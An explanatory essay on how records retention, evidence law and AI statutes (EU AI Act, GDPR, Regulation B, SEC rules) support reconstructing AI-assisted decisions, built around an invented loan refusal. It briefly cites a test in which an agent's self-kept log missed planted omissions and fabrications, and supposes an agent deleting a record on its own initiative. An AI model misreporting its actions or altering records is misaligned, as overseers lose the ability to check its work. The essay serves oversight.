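# Records retention and evidence law as a means of overseeing AI decisions

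## What it takes to reconstruct a decision in which AI took part

Records retention law sets out what information organisations must keep and for how long. Evidence law determines what a court will accept as proof, and rules of procedure require the parties to a lawsuit to show each other relevant material. Legislatures and courts wrote much of this law for paper and later extended it to email and databases. It now also applies to records of decisions that organisations make with artificial intelligence, as when a bank refuses a loan, an insurer declines to cover a treatment or an agency cuts a benefit. Anyone who wants to check such a decision afterwards has to reconstruct it, which means using records to establish what the AI system and the people around it did in that case.

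In an invented case, a woman applies to a lender for $20,000. Her file holds payslips, bank statements and a letter explaining that four months without pay were parental leave. A language model, which the lender rents from an outside provider, turns the file into a half-page summary that mentions a recent gap in income but leaves out the letter. A scoring model from a second supplier takes figures from the application form and returns 612. The lender's guideline minimum is 620, but its loan officers may approve anyone above 600 if they see good reason. The officer has the summary and the score on his screen when he signs a refusal. A year later, the woman complains that the lender turned her down for having had a child.

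### Keeping, handing over, proving

Three bodies of law bear on her complaint, and they grew up apart.

Record-keeping duties depend on the kind of organisation and the kind of document, and they apply whether or not anyone has complained. The American definition of a record for federal agencies originated in a 1943 act. The current version, the U.S. Code's *Definition of records*, covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in public business and keeps, or ought to keep, as evidence of its decisions and other activities. A record has a retention period, the time the organisation must hold it before destroying it. The statute does not cover a private lender, which is subject to separate financial rules. If a federal agency had made the loan, the summary and the score would probably count as records, because the National Archives' *Federal Records Management*,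 a guide for agencies, treats the outputs of an information system as records, with an allowance for transitory ones.

Duties to hand material over start with a dispute or a request. In discovery, a stage of lawsuits chiefly in the United States, each side must give the other what is relevant. Freedom-of-information statutes give the public a comparable claim on government files. These duties can cover material that does not meet the definition of a record, and the National Archives warns agencies that reference copies outside the definition may still be open to discovery. Since a party could defeat discovery by deleting first, courts also require an organisation to stop destroying relevant material once it expects a lawsuit or an investigation. Breaking this preservation duty is spoliation, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, in *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022),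 described as destroying evidence, materially altering it or otherwise failing to preserve it for another's use in litigation. If the lender first had reason to expect a lawsuit when the refused applicant's complaint arrived, the duty did not forbid the year of routine deletion that had already happened.

A court will consider an item only if it is admissible, and one condition of admissibility is authentication, which means showing that the item is what the party offering it says it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) sets a low standard for this. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) explains that the party needs only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is genuine. Testimony from someone with knowledge can be enough, and so can a description of a process that produces accurate results. An IT manager who testifies that a printout came from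 the loan system may well authenticate the summary without showing that it is right about the applicant.

That last route, through evidence about a process or system, confuses authenticity with accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried's complaint that the provision is misplaced, because everything else on the rule's list is a way to authenticate a particular item. A separate American rule for machine-generated evidence is not close to adoption. The judiciary's Standing Committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

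A lender could comply with all of this and still have no account of why it refused her.

### Records, logs and audit trails

People use the words "record", "log" and "audit trail" loosely, but the differences matter when reconstructing a decision. A record is information that a law or rule requires an organisation to keep as evidence of what it did. A log is a set of entries that a system writes automatically as events happen. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* as a "chronological record of system activities". An audit trail is a time-ordered history of who or what created, changed or deleted something.

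In the loan case, the log contains a line showing that the scoring model returned 612 at 14:01. If the officer corrects the applicant's stated income at 14:04, the audit trail shows the old figure, the new figure and the officer's name. The refusal letter is a record if a rule requires the lender to keep it, and the log line is a record only if a rule requires the lender to keep that too.

Definitions of an audit trail differ in how much the trail must record. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for payment cards, uses "audit log" and "audit trail" interchangeably, but the trail must be good enough to reconstruct a transaction "from inception to final results". The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, in the Code of Federal Regulations, require computer-generated, time-stamped trails of every operator action that creates, modifies or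 deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry.

The FDA rule imposes a duty to create records, since a company under it has to run a system that writes the trail. A duty to keep records is weaker because it applies only to those that already exist. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, treats retention as a further question after the creation of documentation. The distinction matters in the law of spoliation. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs lost electronic material, and its committee note, which the e-Discovery Team reproduces, confines the rule to information that a party should have preserved, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve, and lost. A lender whose software never stored the text it sent to the language model has lost nothing. On that wording, it can be safer never to record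 something than to record it and delete it at the wrong moment, which is a perverse incentive if the aim is oversight.

### The seven questions

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, offer a good starting list of the records someone would need to work out what happened to the loan. They draw on English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. For the moment of decision, they recommend keeping the model's inputs and outputs, its parameters and version, time stamps, any exceptional events, and what the user saw and in what form. Where people do part of the work, someone has to document that part as well. They also insist on recording "what actually occurs", since daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure, and a manual that tells officers to read the whole file is poor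 evidence that a particular officer did.

Applied to the refused loan, and with the integrity of the record added, the list sorts itself into seven questions.

| Question | What must survive of the refused loan |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the organisation use AI? | A trace that both models ran on this application |
| 2. Which version, with which settings? | Version identifiers for both models; the lender's standing instructions to the language model; the score guideline then in force |
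| 3. What did the system receive? | The file as it stood that day, letter included; the figures that reached the scoring model |
| 4. What did it put out? | The summary and the score, as the models returned them and as the officer's screen showed them |
| 5. What did the person do with that? | Which documents the officer opened, what he changed, any note he wrote, when he signed |
| 6. What caused the result? | The grounds he gave at the time, and some way to tell the summary's part from the score's and his own |
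| 7. Is the record unaltered? | A history of changes to all of the above, out of reach of the people whose conduct it covers |

A lender can change every summary a language model writes by rewriting its instructions to the model, while the provider's version number stays the same. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) therefore calls for records of who changed which configuration, on which model version and with whose approval.

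### A good file that still falls short

Suppose the lender kept good records, and its system saved the versions, the instructions, the full text of the file, the figures, the summary and the score. An investigator can then answer questions one to four and see at once that the letter was in the language model's input but missing from its output.

The log also shows that the officer opened the case at 14:02 and signed at 14:06. If the software does not record which documents he opened, nobody can tell whether he read the letter. Such a record would help, but it would show only that the letter was on his screen, not that he took it into account. A box marked "I have reviewed this file" adds little. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work through a constructed case of this kind, in which a firm says that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the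 firm. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions held no matching approval. The confirmation establishes only that the interface logged an event. Zhao and colleagues add that even a proper approval does not show what the approver understood.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to what material, and within what limits. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. This is suggestive, because the whole purpose of these documents is to give reasons, but the evidence is thin. The sample is small,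 a language model did the coding with the author checking it, and content moderation is quite different from lending.

The sixth question is harder to answer. The refusal may have come from the missing letter, from a score eight points under the guideline, or from an officer who never approves anyone below 620, whatever the file contains. The saved inputs and outputs are consistent with all three explanations. If the summary caused the refusal, the officer would have approved the application had the summary mentioned parental leave, but nothing in the stored records establishes that. The lender could run the models again on the same file or an altered one (replay, which has difficulties of its own), but it cannot repeat the officer's original judgment in the same way.

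It can ask him, but by then he knows about the complaint. In American administrative law, courts distrust reasons that an agency supplies after the event. Brandes concludes from this that a late explanation may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. The same holds for a private lender. A two-line note written at 14:05 would be better evidence than long testimony given later.

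Incomplete records can do more harm than leaving the question open. Cobbe and colleagues warn that they may point to the wrong source of the problem. If the lender had kept the score and discarded the summary, the application would seem to have been refused simply because its score of 612 was below 620, and investigators would turn to the supplier of the scoring model.

Good technical tools exist for the seventh question, but they have limits. A hash chain gives each log entry a fingerprint of the entry before it, so later tampering can be detected if an outside party holds a copy of the fingerprints. It cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.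 It therefore matters a great deal who writes the log. If a lender is the only author of its own trail, others have to trust that the trail is complete and accurate. If the officer typed a false reason at 14:05, the chain will preserve it, because a hash chain does not check whether entries are true.

### Agents across several companies

The loan passed through two models and one person in one afternoon. AI systems increasingly work as agents, which carry out long series of actions by operating other software. An agent doing the lender's work might fetch bank data from one company, order a score from another, book the refusal in a third company's system and write the letter itself. Each firm would then hold only part of the record, timestamped by its own clock and deleted on its own schedule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that such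 chains may be difficult to reconstruct. Its sensible but non-binding advice is that whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, should keep audit trails coherent across organisations.

On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the current administration calls "Super Intelligence". Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did around the system, and of what the system did. Sample questions in the guidance include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across systems and third parties, and whether the company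 could preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Prosecutors should also ask whether a company's use of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks. Under this arrangement, a model's provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with exceptions that vary by provider.

The memo creates no new obligation and doesn't prescribe how to keep records. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department insists it will not be a "general regulator" of AI. A company doesn't break a rule merely because it cannot reconstruct what its agent did, but prosecutors may think less of its controls. That is a real incentive for firms that expect to deal with prosecutors, but a weak one for others. The EU AI Act goes further and requires logging, though for uses such as credit scoring the requirement applies only from December 2027.

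How well this works is partly an empirical question, and different kinds of evidence address different parts of it. The text of a statute shows what a lender must record, but not whether it did. Examining deployed systems can show what exists by default, which mostly helps with the first four questions. Answering the sixth requires experiments in which someone changes an input and checks whether the result changes. Penalties and court rulings come from cases that a regulator or litigant chose to pursue, so they are a poor guide to how often records are missing. Investigations of past failures come closest to covering all seven questions for a single event, but they exist only where the damage was bad enough for someone to investigate. Cost figures answer none of the seven, though they may explain why an organisation didn't keep the information needed to answer them.

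## What AI-specific laws require to be logged

The EU AI Act requires companies to build automatic logging into high-risk AI systems only. These are systems used for a listed purpose, such as credit scoring, hiring or public benefits, and systems that are a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The logging duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it, and on the deployer, which uses it. Nobody has to comply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the logging rules by sixteen months for the listed purposes, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

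In the loan case, the scoring model that returned 612 clearly falls within a listed use. It is less clear whether the logging duty covers the language model that summarised the file. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in listed uses, including those that only prepare material for an assessment, but never those that profile people. According to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national delegations, a supplier must document why it relies on the exemption, and authorities can override it and fine a supplier that used it to get round the rules. A summary of someone's finances probably amounts to profiling, but if a supplier successfully argued otherwise, the logging duty would not apply to the language model, which was the component that dropped the letter.

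The lender may also be a provider. Under Article 25 of the amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes over the provider's obligations. The firm that built the language model must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and the lender would then have to design logging for a model it cannot inspect.

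### Three purposes and one short list

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes. The first is identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it. The other two are the provider's monitoring of the system after sale and the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

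In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) traced each purpose to the provision behind it and concluded that all three concern the system as a whole. The rules on monitoring after sale, for instance, require data on the system's performance over its lifetime. On that reading, a supplier that logged error rates, crashes and monthly approval figures could plausibly argue that it had complied, even if it kept no record of any individual applicant.

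The Act can also be read as requiring more detailed records. A single loan refusal based on the applicant's parental leave may violate a fundamental right, and nobody will spot it in monthly averages. In guidance for engineers, the appliedAI Institute takes the first purpose to include identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, which is hard to do unless the system stores its inputs. The Institute also acknowledges that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. Until an authority or a court settles the matter, each provider will choose its own reading and will have a financial incentive to store less.

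Article 12(3) lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data behind any match, and who verified the result. This covers the first of the seven questions and parts of the third and fifth. The list omits the system's version and includes inputs only where a search produced a match. The minimum log would therefore help a person the system wrongly matched, but it would contain nothing about a face the system should have recognised and missed.

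For credit, hiring and benefits the Act has no such list.

### What the draft standards add

The legislature expected technical standards to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a harmonised European standard, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. Mahale found that the Commission's request to the standards bodies has only two sentences on logging. They require the drafters to cover all the elements of Article 12, which is the article the standard was meant to fill in.

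In May 2026, the European standards bodies issued a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry on it ran until 20 August. The draft has clauses on logging events that may point to a risk, suggest a substantial modification, support monitoring after sale or help a deployer watch the system. Other clauses cover storage, retention, privacy and protection of the log. Providers would also have to reassess continually which events to log.

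According to its introduction, the draft links logging to levels of traceability and contains requirements for determining exactly which events a system logs. That wording suggests that each provider follows a procedure to draw up its own list. If so, two suppliers of credit scores could both follow the standard and log quite different events. The clauses on remote biometric identification follow the four items in Article 12(3) one by one.

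The European draft cites an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, as a normative reference, so parts of the international text would become requirements of the European standard. According to ISO, 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs in AI systems. The information model could matter a good deal to an investigator who has to combine the logs of three companies, because without one the same field may mean different things in each company's logs. In May 2026 the international text was at the final-draft stage, ahead of the European one but still unpublished. In September, Mahale found no reference in the Official Journal to any harmonised standard under the Act.

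Standards are voluntary in any case. The European Commission reminded delegations that providers can meet their obligations without using one.

### Keeping the logs and getting at them

Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation available to authorities for ten years. Article 19, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The documentation can therefore be kept twenty times as long as the logs, as Mahale points out. It explains how the system's components fit together, but not which version handled a particular application.

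The applicant in the loan case complained after a year, by which time a lender that treated six months as sufficient would have deleted the logs. For credit, an "appropriate" period should last at least as long as a refused applicant has to bring a claim. A regulator could insist on that reading, but none has yet had occasion to. A separate clause requires banks and other regulated financial firms to keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already makes them keep.

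Both retention duties cover only logs under the party's own control. The lender and its two suppliers could each comply by keeping their own part, and nobody has to assemble the full record. The duties also cover only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. The officer opened the file and signed the refusal in ordinary case-management software. If that software is separate from the AI system, the Act doesn't require anyone to keep a log of the four minutes he took.

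Under Article 21, a provider must give authorities access to its logs on a reasoned request, to the extent that it controls them. The applicant has no such right. If she suspects discrimination, her best route is probably an equality body. The European Union rewrote Article 77 in 2026 so that bodies protecting fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. That authority must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. Many countries are not ready for this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists five member states that had notified the Commission of a central contact point, and three more whose choice was not yet final.

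A company that breaks its logging or retention duties can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized companies). Some papers wrongly give 7%, which is the ceiling for prohibited practices such as social scoring. The 3% tier covers the general duties of providers and deployers but not Article 86, the right to an explanation, so national law mostly determines the penalties for refusing an explanation. The exception is systems under the direct supervision of the Commission's AI Office, where a breach of any applicable provision now falls in the 3% tier. This exception is unlikely to apply to the loan, because systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules stay outside the AI Office's exclusive remit (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

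### The refused loan under the Act

Suppose all these duties were already in force and both models counted as high-risk.

| Question | What the Act secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the organisation use AI? | The deployer must inform people that it uses a listed system in decisions about them (Article 26(11)) | Use of systems that escape the high-risk class |
| 2. Which version, with which settings? | Technical documentation, kept for ten years | The version that ran that day; the lender's instructions to the language model |
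| 3. What did the system receive? | No minimum content, except for biometric matches | The application file, including the letter; the figures sent for scoring |
| 4. What did it put out? | No minimum content | The summary and the score |
| 5. What did the person do with that? | A competent person must oversee the system (Article 26(2)) | What the officer opened, read and changed |
| 6. What caused the result? | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Any record against which to check the explanation |
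| 7. Is the record unaltered? | After a serious incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings on the causes before it has informed the authorities (Article 73(6)) | Protection of the log itself |

The gaps at questions three and four are the surprising ones, since storing inputs and outputs is technically simple. Many suppliers will store them anyway because their engineers need them to fix faults. The Act would then require those suppliers to keep these logs for six months, which is useful but much weaker than requiring them to log the data in the first place.

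The fifth question remains open for a different reason. Answering it requires evidence of the officer's conduct, while the Act regulates AI systems. The Act does require the lender to give him training, authority and support, but the lender can document all of that without recording whether he looked at anything beyond the summary.

The Act's text is even harder to apply to AI agents. Mahale searched the provisions on documentation and record-keeping and did not find the words "agent", "orchestration" or "reasoning". The Act treats a chain of models, searches and tools as one system, so its logging duty doesn't distinguish the step that fetched the bank data from the step that recorded the refusal.

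Mahale proposes a specification with four levels to fill the gap. The lowest level corresponds to what the Act requires. The second lets an investigator recover, in order, the steps behind one decision. The third lets the investigator rerun a single step with a different action while keeping the original randomness in the rest of the run, which Mahale's methods for finding causes require. The highest adds what an attribution needs to withstand hostile scrutiny, including a statement of its own uncertainty. No provider has tried to meet the specification, and its cost estimates are reasoned rather than measured, so it is best read as a list of what is missing from the law. Moving from the lowest level to the second seems most urgent for a case like the loan, and according to Mahale most monitoring software already provides the second level.

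### A right to an explanation before there are logs

The EU postponed the logging duties but did not change Article 86. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of a listed high-risk system, except systems in critical infrastructure. The person need only consider that the decision adversely affected her health, safety or fundamental rights.

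Article 86, which gives people in the EU a right to an explanation, has applied since 2 August 2026. The duties to log, to document and to give authorities access to logs begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Mahale argues that this leaves a gap of about sixteen months in which people have that right but nobody has to keep the records needed to produce an explanation or check it.

The weak point in this argument is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, along with the logging duties. In December 2025, when the postponement was still a proposal, the European Commission said that no system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply, so Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect. The final regulation changed how the dates are set but still deferred Article 6.

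The Commission's slides do not bind a court, but a lender that refused an Article 86 request in late 2026 would have a good defence. Someone seeking an explanation today could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list exists whether or not Article 6 applies. This reading seems weaker, because a listed system may still be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3), and nobody can use those exemptions until Article 6 applies.

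Much of Mahale's complaint stands despite the objection, because the record will still be thin when the right takes effect. Article 86 sets no time limit for asking, so a request may arrive after the lender has deleted the logs. It also doesn't cover how the system produced its output. The lender could reply that an officer had considered a score and an automated summary, and that the main elements were a recent gap in income and a score below the guideline. This would be true, but the applicant would not learn that the summary had left out her letter. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The lender's reply would let her dispute the importance of the gap in income, but she wouldn't know to challenge the omission of her letter.

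The EU attributed the delay to late standards and to member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had wanted the starting date to depend on its finding that standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected that in favour of fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas recounts. The duty to log will therefore begin on 2 December 2027 even if the standard is unfinished, unless the legislature moves the date again.

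### Systems already on the market

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) may matter more than the sixteen months. For high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date, the Act applies to their operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, once one unit has been sold in time, other units of the same type and model can go on sale later without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

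A scoring model that first went on sale in November 2027 could remain in use for years with no duty to log. Deployers are operators too, so on the plain wording a lender using that model would not owe an Article 86 explanation either. An applicant refused in 2029 might have no log of the decision and no right to an explanation, even though a competing lender's customer would have both because its system was newer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline.

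The size of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change in design. The recital describes identical units, which suits a scanner better than an online service. If replacing the underlying language model counts, most products built on such models will lose the exemption within months, because suppliers replace the models so often. A conventional credit scorecard may run unchanged for years and would keep the exemption longest. The rule also creates a poor incentive for a safety law, because it rewards suppliers for releasing products before the deadline and leaving them unchanged afterwards.

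### The explanation right in data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a related right, regardless of when the AI Act's provisions take effect. Under Article 15, a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet carried out an automated assessment of her creditworthiness.

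The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that a company might instead show how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

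This comes closer to the sixth question than anything in the AI Act. To say what would have happened if the woman's data had been different, the company needs the data it used and either the model from that time or a reliable account of it. But the GDPR doesn't prescribe a log for this purpose, and its limits on storing personal data discourage keeping one. A company that has replaced its model may therefore be unable to provide an explanation that the law requires.

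The right is also seriously limited because it applies mainly to decisions based solely on automated processing, and in the loan case an officer signed. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court treated the production of a credit score as an automated decision in itself where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The applicant could try to show that the officer's signature was a formality because he never approved anyone below 620. She would need records of his other decisions to prove it, and the lender holds them. Even if she succeeded, the explanation would cover the score but probably not the summary.

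Article 86 could fill this gap, since it covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides much of what it offers. That may be true of fully automated decisions, but where a person makes the final decision, as is common in lending and benefits, Article 86 adds a right that the GDPR usually does not provide.

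### California and Colorado

Since 1 October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years from the making of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. The rules also apply to software that only assists a human decision. Once an employer knows of a complaint, it must keep the relevant material until the case is over.

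If the woman had applied for a job in California instead of a loan, these rules would have covered the file, the summary and the score, and all three should still have existed when she complained a year later. The rules deal with questions three and four, which the EU Act leaves open, and they require records to be kept for eight times as long as the EU minimum. However, an employer has to preserve only what it created or received, so the rules don't cover text that its software never stored. The EU Act, by contrast, imposes a duty to create logs, but their required content is uncertain and the minimum period for keeping them is short.

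Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems and keep the assessments for at least three years after they stopped using a system. Deployers would also have had to give people a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how far the AI system had contributed. The legislature first delayed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower statute on automated decision-making, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

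The new law drops the impact assessments but keeps a duty to notify people and to explain adverse decisions. Companies must retain for three years the records that demonstrate their compliance. A lender could probably meet this record-keeping requirement with copies of its notices and explanations. The copies would show that the lender had told the applicant something, and when, but an investigator would need the file and the summary to check whether the explanation was right.

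## What record-keeping rules in finance and health care cover

Regulation B, which is far older than any AI statute, would already have required an American lender to keep most of the refused applicant's file. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It requires a creditor to keep a consumer's application, and any other written or recorded information it used in evaluating her, for 25 months after telling her the decision. The letter about parental leave was part of the application. The officer had the summary and the score on his screen when he refused her, so the lender presumably used them and should still have had both when she complained a year later.

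Regulation B doesn't mention AI, but in this case it preserves more of what the system received and put out than the EU AI Act guarantees. It applies to information a lender uses, whichever machine produced it. The rule is much weaker on other records. It doesn't require a record of the two models' versions or of which documents the officer opened, and the lender's standing instructions to the language model are at best a borderline case.

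The official commentary to Regulation B also has an exception for computerised decisions, which lets a creditor keep only the application items it entered into a system if the system decides on those items alone. That was reasonable for a scorecard with a dozen inputs. In the loan case, the lender must keep the whole file because an officer made the decision. If the lender replaced him with an automated decision based on the score alone, it could discard the letter. The duty to keep evidence therefore shrinks as decisions become more automated, which is the opposite of what anyone overseeing automation would want.

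The 25-month retention period is also shorter than the five years she has to sue under the Act. Unless the lender knows of an investigation or a lawsuit, it may lawfully delete the file nearly three years before her time to sue runs out.

Regulation B also gives her a right to specific reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just tell her that she missed a qualifying score. Under the commentary, the reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender combines a score with a person's judgment, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. Her score of 612 left the officer free to approve her application, so she failed on his judgment, and the reasons should come from what he reviewed. If he read only the summary, the accurate reason is a recent gap in income. A reason that the lender wrote down within weeks has the same value as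 any note made at the time, but it wouldn't reveal the missing letter, because a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

Banks may hold better evidence about model versions, because their supervisors have long issued guidance on managing models. On 17 April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced the guidance they had used since 2011 with new guidance, published by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is expected to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what the agencies withdrew, including 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

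The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies explained that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker. Other AI models remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary. At a large bank, the guidance would therefore cover the scoring model that returned 612 but not the language model that dropped the letter. This division is odd, since supervisors understand scorecards far better than they understand language models.

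The practical loss is probably modest. This kind of guidance covers how a bank documents, tests and approves a model as a whole, so it helps establish which version was in use but not what information the model received about one applicant. It also isn't binding. KPMG (2026) reports that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, only where weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so the gap may be temporary.

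### Securities firms and the status of a prompt

Securities law requires many more records than credit law does. Two rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) apply to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form it must keep them. The current text, in the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires firms to keep the main ledgers of trades and holdings for six years. They must keep communications for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. These communications include internal memoranda and anything else the firm sends or receives that relates to its "business as such". According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, that phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and the SEC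 has never defined it.

The rule provides strong evidence of whether a record has been altered. Until 2023 a firm that kept electronic records had to store them in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, which its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains for smaller firms. A firm may now use a system that permits changes if it keeps a complete time-stamped audit trail for the whole retention period. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and, "if applicable", which individual made it, along with anything else needed to re-create the original.

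Suppose a broker's assistant software drafts a note of a customer meeting, and the broker later deletes a sentence recording that the customer wanted no risky investments. An examiner can recover the sentence, the time of the deletion and the broker's name from the audit trail, but only if the note counts as a record. The SEC chose this design so that firms could rely on their ordinary business systems. The trail's identity field was written for people, so if an AI agent deletes the sentence on its own initiative, there may be no individual to name.

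One paragraph of Rule 17a-4 comes close to what AI oversight needs. Firms that run computer reports to spot unusual activity in customers' accounts must either keep the reports for eighteen months or regenerate them when a regulator asks. If the system has changed and can no longer produce a report in its original form, the firm must attach a record explaining each change that affected it. If the firm can't reproduce the report at all, it must hand over the parameters it used at the time. The drafters saw that stored data are of limited use without the state of the system that processed them. But they could assume that an unchanged program gives the same report twice, which is much less safe to assume of a language model.

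None of this settles whether a prompt is a record. In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan give the example of a compliance officer who uses his personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts the procedure, which lacks key elements. When FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, asks who wrote it, the officer admits that he kept neither his prompts nor the responses.

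One argument against treating his prompts as records is that a "communication" ordinarily involves two people. On this view, a prompt is like a search query or a spreadsheet instruction, which nobody archives as correspondence. Diamond and Sheridan add two arguments from the rule's wording. The first is that drafting a compliance procedure may not be part of the firm's "business as such", which is trading securities. The second is that because the rule expressly mentions inter-office memoranda, it may cover no other kind of one-sided writing.

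On the other side, they observe that a prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may be able to read it. FINRA already holds firms responsible for what their chatbots tell customers and expects them to keep those messages. Prompts and responses also resemble an exchange of messages, and an examiner would want them because they show how much care went into the procedure.

The argument that a prompt is a communication because the provider's staff might read it is the least convincing. On that argument alone, a firm could take its prompts outside the rule by running the model on its own computers, even though they would be just as useful to an examiner. The argument from the rule's purpose is better, but it would also cover many things that nobody calls communications, since those would interest an examiner too.

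The "business as such" argument is now somewhat weaker. In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, decided in February 2026, a firm argued that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and did not cover some of its employees' text messages, including ones on compliance matters. The federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the claims, remarking that "as of now, the rules say what they say" (quoted in Choe and Patrone 2026). Because the case concerned messages between people, it does not change the meaning of "communication".

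In practice, the dispute is limited to material that stays in the chat window. Once an employee emails an AI-written paragraph to a customer or circulates it as a memo, the email or memo is a communication regardless of who drafted it. The status of unsent material remains uncertain, though it can be the most important evidence for reconstructing a decision. If a broker asks a model four times whether a fund suits a retired customer, forwards only the fourth answer and doesn't keep the others, the record will look complete but won't show the first three answers.

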